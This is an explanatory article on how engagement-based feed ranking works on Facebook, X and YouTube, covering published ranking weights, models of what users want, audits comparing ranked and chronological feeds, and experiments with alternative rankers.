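On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had not done enough to assess and limit the risk from scam ads. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had listed these ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the Commission thought the risk had stayed largely the same over that period. A Commission spokesman said that nearly one in three ads on Facebook and Instagram in Europe leads to fraud, phishing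 or malware, according to Report's *EC accuses Meta of failing to effectively combat financial fraud* (2026). That figure is far higher than Meta's 10.1%, but it is a share of ads rather than revenue, and the article does not explain how the Commission arrived at it.

Meta "flat out" rejected the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta's staff had anticipated $1 billion in penalties and thought the company earned $7 billion a year from the most obvious scam ads.

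## How does a feed score the posts between the ads?

Posts in a feed go through much the same steps as ads, from a pool of candidates to a ranking score. X, formerly Twitter, starts with a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026. But nobody bids to place an ordinary post. An advertiser tells the platform what a click is worth in money, while a comment on a friend's photo has no price, so the platform's staff decide how much it counts.

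### A weighted sum of predictions

The usual score looks like this:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + w₄ × expected seconds of viewing − w₅ × P(negative feedback)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the other probabilities are defined the same way. Negative feedback means hiding the post, reporting it or muting its author. The numbers w₁ to w₅ are the weights.

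Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with comments weighted 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post 2 | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Post 2 ranks first once a comment counts for more than three likes. Post 1 might be a holiday photo and post 2 a political quarrel, where an insult adds as much to the score as a kind comment. Giving negative feedback a weight can reverse the order. If 0.1% of users would hide post 1 and 1% would hide post 2, subtracting 30 times the probability of hiding lowers the scores to 0.22 and 0.19, which puts post 1 first again.

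The prediction model's training data can't show how many likes a comment should be worth, so people choose the weights. They can A/B test several values and keep whichever does best on the launch metric, but then the weights depend on who chose that metric.

Weights also make up for the rarity of some actions. In August 2026, X gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. JOPR explains that the formula multiplies these weights by the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, and does not count the likes and reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread soon after, is therefore mistaken. For a viewer with a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.02.

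Further rules then adjust the sum. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and with each later post that percentage falls halfway towards a floor of 25%. The software that inserts the ads can also move posts so that each ad appears next to suitable content.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

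Before 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, including many that viewers opened and then abandoned. In a post for its video creators, YouTube (2012) announced that it would instead favour videos that increased the time a viewer spent on the site, counting the next video and the ones after it. Under this objective, a two-minute video that leads to another 20 minutes of viewing scores higher than a ten-minute video after which the viewer leaves.

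YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views fell sharply, but just as many people visited the site and watch time rose significantly. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though other changes to the site that year may explain some of the increase. YouTube later applied the same objective to its search results, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

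The company said that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and gave video makers more chances to earn money. It also compared its 4 billion hours of viewing a month with the several hours a day that households spent watching television. A system designed to maximise watch time should increase it whether or not viewers are happier, so the increase is weak evidence about happiness. The number of visits, which held steady, is slightly better evidence because it wasn't the target.

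In response, some video makers shortened their videos, hoping that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs. YouTube told them that neither would help, because it was measuring the whole viewing session.

YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers how satisfied they were with a video. The answers can distinguish an hour someone enjoyed from an hour they regret, which watch time can't. But most people don't fill in surveys, so using the answers for ranking requires a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

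### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would prioritise interactions between friends and family, which it called meaningful social interactions. Facebook did not publish the weights, but Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported on them from leaked internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, for the Washington Post. From 2017, the ranking formula counted an emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five likes. According to an October 2026 opinion piece by the political analyst Mike Salem, the Wall Street Journal also used internal documents to report that reshares counted for more than likes.

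Facebook's critics think these weights reward provocation. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had a commercial reason for them, since posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged and its business depended on engagement. Some staff saw the risk early, including one who warned that the feed might contain more controversial posts than agreeable ones and that the change could let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

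The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the formula. It argued that an emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a like because people choose it less often, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Washington Post of misinforming readers about the weighting.

The Cato Institute's figures suggest that the fivefold weight mostly helped posts that people loved, but they are less informative about the posts that made people angry. However rare angry reactions were elsewhere, a 4% chance of one raised a post's score as much as a 20% chance of a like. Facebook's stated aim and its critics' complaint can both be accurate. The company may have wanted friends to talk to one another, but comments and reactions were only a proxy for that, and arguments produce plenty of both.

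Facebook's own research supported part of the criticism, finding in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, "civic toxicity" and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaks. Reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of such posts, and by late 2021 Facebook had cut it to zero. Engagement did not change as a result, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the Washington Post article. If that is right, Facebook had been giving angry posts extra reach without gaining any engagement.

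These findings concern what the feed contained. As Salem notes, the leaks don't prove that algorithms alone cause political polarisation.

Other numbers in the formula were much larger than five. Facebook multiplied the scores of some live videos by as much as 600 until the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, after which it capped the multiplier at 60. A post's score had no upper limit, so a penalty could have little effect on the ranking of the most popular posts. If a post scores 1,000 and its rivals score 100, halving its score to 500 still leaves it far ahead.

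### The "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook tried to put users' judgements into the ranking. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the project, based on internal posts seen by the New York Times. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". They were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had reached many people. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and ranked those posts lower in the feed.

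In early tests, users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this measure, called sessions. An internal summary described the results as good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, probably because a small cut in a post's score, like a small penalty on a suspect ad, changes the order only where two scores were already close. Sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

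Sessions acted much like a hard constraint here, although the approved version may also have been the best available compromise. Bing's argument that sessions indicate satisfaction doesn't settle the question for Facebook, because Facebook's users were judging a post's effect on the world, and someone can enjoy a post while thinking it harms others.

A Facebook spokesman said the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. Other considerations did influence the feed. After the US election in November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal scores for the quality of news publishers, according to three people who knew of the decision. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages on the right and the left became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive said Facebook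 had always meant it to be temporary.

Politics may also have influenced how Facebook used a model that detected posts likely to provoke hateful comments. The company applied it only to groups, not to pages. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found the model would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this. He said that the model could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments, and that hostile users could reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse.

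### The weights that Twitter and X published

In 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation system, along with documentation listing the weights used to score posts, which it soon revised. An early analysis, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, valued a reply at 27 retweets, while the updated file reproduced in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* put it at 13.5. A reply that the original author then responded to had a weight of 75, as Social Media Today also reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* supports the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also notes that platforms change their weights often, so a published list soon goes out of date.

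X replaced this system with one built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The company published code for the new system in January 2026 and again in May. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X claimed in the documentation to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". A feature is an input to the model, such as a count of an author's recent posts. The system still uses hand-set weights, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation for an early 2026 version, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predictions. But these releases left out the numbers, and researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) did not find the January code useful for understanding how X works.

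Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes a much larger release in August 2026, which included the numbers. X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from evading them, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR found about 60 predictions in the released code, each multiplied by a constant from a configuration file. The constants were still changing in December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick, an X user, reads each release with the help of a language model, and JOPR also used AI to read the code, so their figures could contain errors.

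| Predicted action | 2023, updated file | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post, where the two users follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

A weight matters only relative to the others. Between August and December, X increased the penalty for "not interested" but increased the weight of a like proportionally more, so the penalty went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

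X added the higher weight for mutual followers to reduce "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in August that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait. 404 Media reported his comment in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which also covers research on whether X's feed matches its users' stated values. Bier said that X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for this. The boost in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making the weight four times as large.

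The boost lifts friends' posts above an infuriating post without changing the infuriating post's score. Suppose a stranger's infuriating post has a 15% chance of a reply and a friend's post has a 5% chance. At a weight of 5, replies add 0.75 to the stranger's score and 0.25 to the friend's. The boost raises the friend's 0.25 to 1.00, which puts the friend's post ahead if the rest of their scores are equal.

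By December X also had labels for posts that fish for replies, and its documentation says that predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's score. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. In October the company's owner, Elon Musk, had announced better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read to the end. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that X did not disclose how much these predictions would count, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

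Publishing the weights also reveals less than it once did. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any bias towards particular kinds of content now lies inside the trained model, where reading the code won't uncover it. Outsiders also can't check that X's servers run the code and weights the company publishes.

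## Does ranking by engagement show people what they want?

A feed that ranks posts by predicted likes, replies and viewing time treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two probably agree for a friend's holiday photo, but people also spend evenings on things they later regret and reply to posts they wish they had never seen.

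### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl, so a well-meaning host who refills it could make things worse. The platform in the paper's mathematical model also aims only to make users happy, not to earn ad revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

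Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While it is interested, it gets an average value of v from each post, and its interest continues after each post with probability q. The time a post takes would be worth W if the user spent it on something else.

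A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that the reflective self would like to leave, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self does. This adds p/(1 − p) posts, and each of them costs the user W. The averages for a whole visit are:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

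The reflective self also decides whether to visit. It foresees the second phase, so the user stays away if the net value would be negative. The table shows an invented user with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Posts in the feed | p | q | Posts seen per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| More compulsive still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
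| Slightly more again | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

As the posts become more compulsive, visits lengthen from 10 posts to 19 while the user gets less and less from them, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only compulsiveness changes, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net value. They compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. The platform can't predict the user's departure from session length alone, because a 19-post visit worth 1 to the user is almost as long as a 20-post visit worth 20.

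Engagement and net value rise together if p is zero and the platform changes its posts in ways that raise both v and q. They can also rise together up to a point if compulsive posts are also better. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.9. Visits lengthen throughout, and net value climbs from 10 to a peak of 14.7 when p reaches 0.68. As p rises further, visits approach about 30 posts, but net value falls to zero. Neither removing every compulsive post nor maximising engagement would maximise net value here.

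Even a user with no impulsive self can spend longer on a feed and get less from it. If q rises to 0.95 while v falls to 1.2, a visit lasts 20 posts instead of 10 but is worth only 4.

The reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visits is better evidence of value than their length. This gives some support to Bing's use of sessions per user. But people in the model keep visiting as long as they expect any net value, so visits could hold steady even if the feed's value fell by 90%.

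Real users probably foresee less than the model's users. Someone who underestimates how long they will scroll may keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, so the platform doesn't even see them leave, which would have been a late sign of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the mix of posts stays the same throughout a visit, whereas a real feed can adjust as the user scrolls.

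Impulsive scrolling may also have some value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose content that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So the conflict between the two selves seems real, but the impulsive self gets some enjoyment that the model leaves out.

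### An objective with something missing

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a designer who cares about several things but gives the machine an objective that includes only some of them. In their example, the designer of a recommender values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the squares of these four amounts at 100.

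The designer puts ad revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Diversity is hard to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no value can fall below zero.

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
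| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed started with very little revenue or engagement. A designer who checked partway would conclude that the objective was good. But the system keeps optimising, and overall value ends up lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, this eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes.

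They prove that if the optimisation settles, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum. The system could then improve the objective by giving up a little diversity and using the freed space to raise revenue, so it would not yet have settled.

A second theorem shows that, for any level of overall value, however low, the optimisation will end up at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds for every incomplete objective that rewards more of what it mentions, provided that pushing any attribute to an extreme always ruins the overall value. (Formally, the achievable states with at least a given overall value must form a closed and bounded set.) If gains elsewhere could make up for an attribute that fell without limit, the loss would no longer be guaranteed.

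Some of these assumptions fit real feeds well. Attention is limited, and a post on the screen displaces another. But the theorem also assumes that the omitted attributes affect the objective only by competing for resources. On a real platform, people who dislike the feed may leave, so an objective that counts visits captures some of the damage.

Engineers also change the objective's weights over time and reject candidates that damage protected metrics. A user can close the app, which limits what they lose from their own feed, but not what they lose if everyone else's feed makes public life worse. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a feed to neglect whatever its objective omits, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be.

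Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the objective depend on the whole state of the world, for example by penalising large changes to things it otherwise leaves out. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals as conditions change. In the table, the designer would switch the objective to diversity and well-being once those had dropped to 5.

Facebook made a revision of this kind in September 2020, when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its own research had linked such reactions to misinformation about two years earlier. The delay shows that such revisions are difficult, because somebody has to notice that an omitted attribute is getting worse, and designers often omit attributes because they can't measure them.

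### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Finding out whether engagement and value diverge in practice, and not only in a model, requires people's judgements of real posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected such judgements from 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, as a chronological timeline for comparison.

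Participants then saw the posts from both timelines in random order. They said what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the other political side and how the post changed their opinion of each side.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary from post to post. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

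| | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Readers also felt slightly happier after posts from the ranked timeline, so the ranking favoured strong feelings in general. But among political posts, it increased anger far more than any other emotion.

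Participants liked the ranked timeline slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. So for political posts, more engagement went with less of what people said they wanted, as it did for the invented user in the table. The small overall gain suggests that the ranking did better with non-political posts.

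Many earlier studies found that angry posts attract more engagement, but people might have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparison with the chronological timeline accounts for that choice. Some people might still want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, so Milli and colleagues asked users about each post separately.

They also used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. From the twenty or so posts, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These posts were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in Twitter's ranked timeline.

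The improvement came almost entirely from showing readers fewer posts from their political opponents. The new timeline contained less hostility towards readers' own side, but about as much towards their opponents as before. It made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. People who choose their own posts may therefore end up with a more agreeable but narrower feed.

This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no extra posts from the reader's own side. The pool of posts was also small, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of it. With millions of posts to draw on, a platform might find civil posts from political opponents that people would be glad to read.

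The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also had to judge every post, including those they would normally have scrolled past. X has since replaced the ranking system that the study examined, so the effect sizes apply to Twitter in early 2023 rather than X today.

### What people value and what makes them reply

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values expressed in X's feed with its users' own values. Its participants were 715 US users of X, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a survey about 19 basic values from a long-established psychological theory, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected the posts from the accounts they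 followed and the posts in their For You feed, which X ranks. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

From these labels, Epstein and colleagues worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. They then checked whether the values the ranking promoted most were the ones each user held most strongly. In the table, 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

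| Match with the user's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | – | – |
| Values that the ranking promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to follow accounts that fitted their values fairly well. But X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well. It favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts about caring for others. In a repeat of the study, the match was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

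Replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. A ranking system that predicts replies doesn't distinguish wanting more of something from being outraged by it. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a 2% chance of a reply added more to a post's score than a 50% chance of a like. If someone argues with a post, the system can therefore learn to show them similar posts, which lead to more arguments that it also counts as interest.

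The data on this point are limited. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies. If that share applies to the 961 actions with value labels, which came from 149 people, the result is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch. The gap between the parties could also arise because the posts that do well across X mostly express values closer to those of Republicans. X's former head of product says the company has since changed how replies count, to reduce posts that provoke anger.

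In the study, likes and reposts matched users' values well, and only Democrats' replies went against them on average. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, goes further than this evidence when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than the answers Milli and colleagues collected. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to read about a royal wedding or a debate in the church. But people may not notice when a feed doesn't match their values. Participants thought that X promoted values slightly in line with their own, but the actual match was much worse.

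### What people learn to post

Both audits treated the available posts as fixed, but ranking also affects what people write. Someone who posts a careful explanation and an angry joke may see that more people read the joke, and write more jokes. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement acts as a selection environment, which rewards some messages and gradually changes the supply of information for everyone.

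A small advantage in reach can have a large effect if writers respond to it repeatedly. Suppose 20% of posts are angry, an angry post reaches 1.5 times as many people as a calm one, and each month people write angry and calm posts in proportion to the audience each kind had the month before. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by half every month. The angry share rises to 27% after one month and 74% after six, even if no reader's taste changes.

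Real people respond less mechanically, because they also post to keep in touch with friends or to say what they think. But those who want an audience do adapt, like the video makers who changed the length of their videos when YouTube began to favour watch time. Research published in PNAS in 2025 found that a user's lower-quality news posts draw more engagement than the same user's higher-quality ones, so people who post both have a reason to post more of the lower-quality ones.

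This effect makes ranking hard to study by comparing feeds. After six months in the example, 74% of the posts in a chronological feed would also be angry, because it draws on the same posts. An audit might find only a modest difference between the two feeds and miss most of the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effects of Twitter's ranking on anger and hostility could therefore be larger than those they measured. Their chronological timeline may also have reflected earlier recommendations, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them.

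Experiments that change the feeds of a small share of users have the same weakness, because nearly everyone who posts still faces the old incentives. Clementson argues that this could explain how feeds can pose serious risks to the information that everyone shares, even though results are mixed on whether they change people's opinions. His article is a commentary and doesn't measure how much of the supply of content has changed or how quickly. An experiment that finds no effect on individual readers leaves open whether the effect on supply is large or zero.

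### The case for engagement

Engagement has advantages over survey answers as a measure of what people want. People produce it whenever they use a feed, so a prediction model has far more of it to learn from. Behaviour is also harder to fake than an opinion. Somebody may tell a researcher they want balanced political reporting because it sounds respectable, and then never read any. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than statements.

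For much of what people see, engagement seems to reflect what they want. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the ranked timeline as a whole, and in Epstein and colleagues' study, the posts people liked and reposted fitted their values. A platform that ignored all engagement data would probably serve its users worse.

Neither audit disputes that people engage often and sincerely. But a sincere angry reply is evidence of anger, and ranking by engagement treats it as a reason to show the person more of the same. The case against ranking by engagement is therefore strongest for political posts and for replies, where people have given direct evidence that they react to things they don't want. It is much weaker for hobbies, music or news from friends.

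Ranking by stated preferences also has problems. Stanford HAI reports that Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", although he suspects many people would choose to see a range of opinions if they stopped to think about it. People who say they would return to a service that follows their ideals may not actually return.

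A platform can rank by both engagement and users' survey answers. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and include those predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that doing so can make users more likely to stay. Engagement still dominates the score, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because platforms that earn their money from advertising have a reason to keep people scrolling.

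## What changes when a feed is ranked by something else?

Before a platform stops ranking its feed by engagement, it needs to know how much use and advertising income it would lose and what its users would gain. Milli and colleagues asked people to judge posts in a questionnaire, but that can't show how people would behave if they used the new feed every day. To find that out, researchers have to change real feeds for a random sample of users. Some have done this with a platform's help, and others have used browser extensions, which hide or rearrange posts after the platform sends them but before the user sees them.

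### Newest posts first

The best-known test of a chronological feed took place during the 2020 US election, when Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give one to a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content, although Facebook users saw less uncivil language. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

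Critics have questioned the study's timing because Facebook temporarily boosted higher-quality news publishers after the election. If the boost improved the comparison group's feeds, the experiment may understate how much a chronological feed differs from Facebook's ordinary ranking. It may also make the chronological feed look worse on untrustworthy content than it would at another time.

A later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

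When people switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and their political views stayed the same. Switching the other way raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current affairs 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

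Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why the effect ran in only one direction. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts they found through it.

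The two groups may also differ in other ways, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but personality differences could still contribute to it. The results also predate X's current ranking system.

Twitter's ranked feed had a political lean before Elon Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared the ranked feed with the chronological feed that the company kept for a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

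However, a chronological feed does not necessarily contain better news. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a three-week study in which X users saw only one kind of timeline during the second week. The ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. The change affected how people used X but made little difference to what they thought of it.

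### Hiding hostile posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues kept the platforms' rankings but hid the rudest posts. In the experiment, which one of them describes in ProMarket, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension for six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a randomly chosen group of these users, the extension hid every post or comment that a language classifier predicted at least two people in ten would consider rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

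Daily time spent on Facebook fell by about 9%, and users saw and clicked on fewer ads. If the same drop happened across all of Facebook and the number of ads per minute stayed the same, the company would need to earn about 10% more per ad to make up for the loss. Engagement fell less on Twitter, and least on YouTube. People partly compensated by spending more time on other social media, such as Reddit, so competitors got some of the benefit of a cleaner feed.

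A second experiment, with 4,120 people, helps explain the fall. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments below them, but they did not consistently value the experience more. When asked how much money they would want to read similar posts again, they asked for more after seeing some toxic posts. Curiosity can therefore raise engagement with posts that people would rather avoid.

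The users who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, its users might write fewer of them.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower target, posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Their browser extension changed the position of these posts in X's ranked feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report that moving the posts down for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points, measured as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

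### Ranking for common ground

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test of five alternative rankers, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users in the United States. They randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to one of the five rankers or a control group.

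| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
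| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

The first two rankers both score posts for bridging qualities, but the second also subtracts a score for hostile ones. If one post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for hostility, and another scores 0.4 and 0.1, the first ranker puts the 0.6 post on top. The second ranker gives the posts 0.1 and 0.3, so the order reverses. Only the second ranker reduced polarisation significantly, but the difference between the two rankers could be due to chance.

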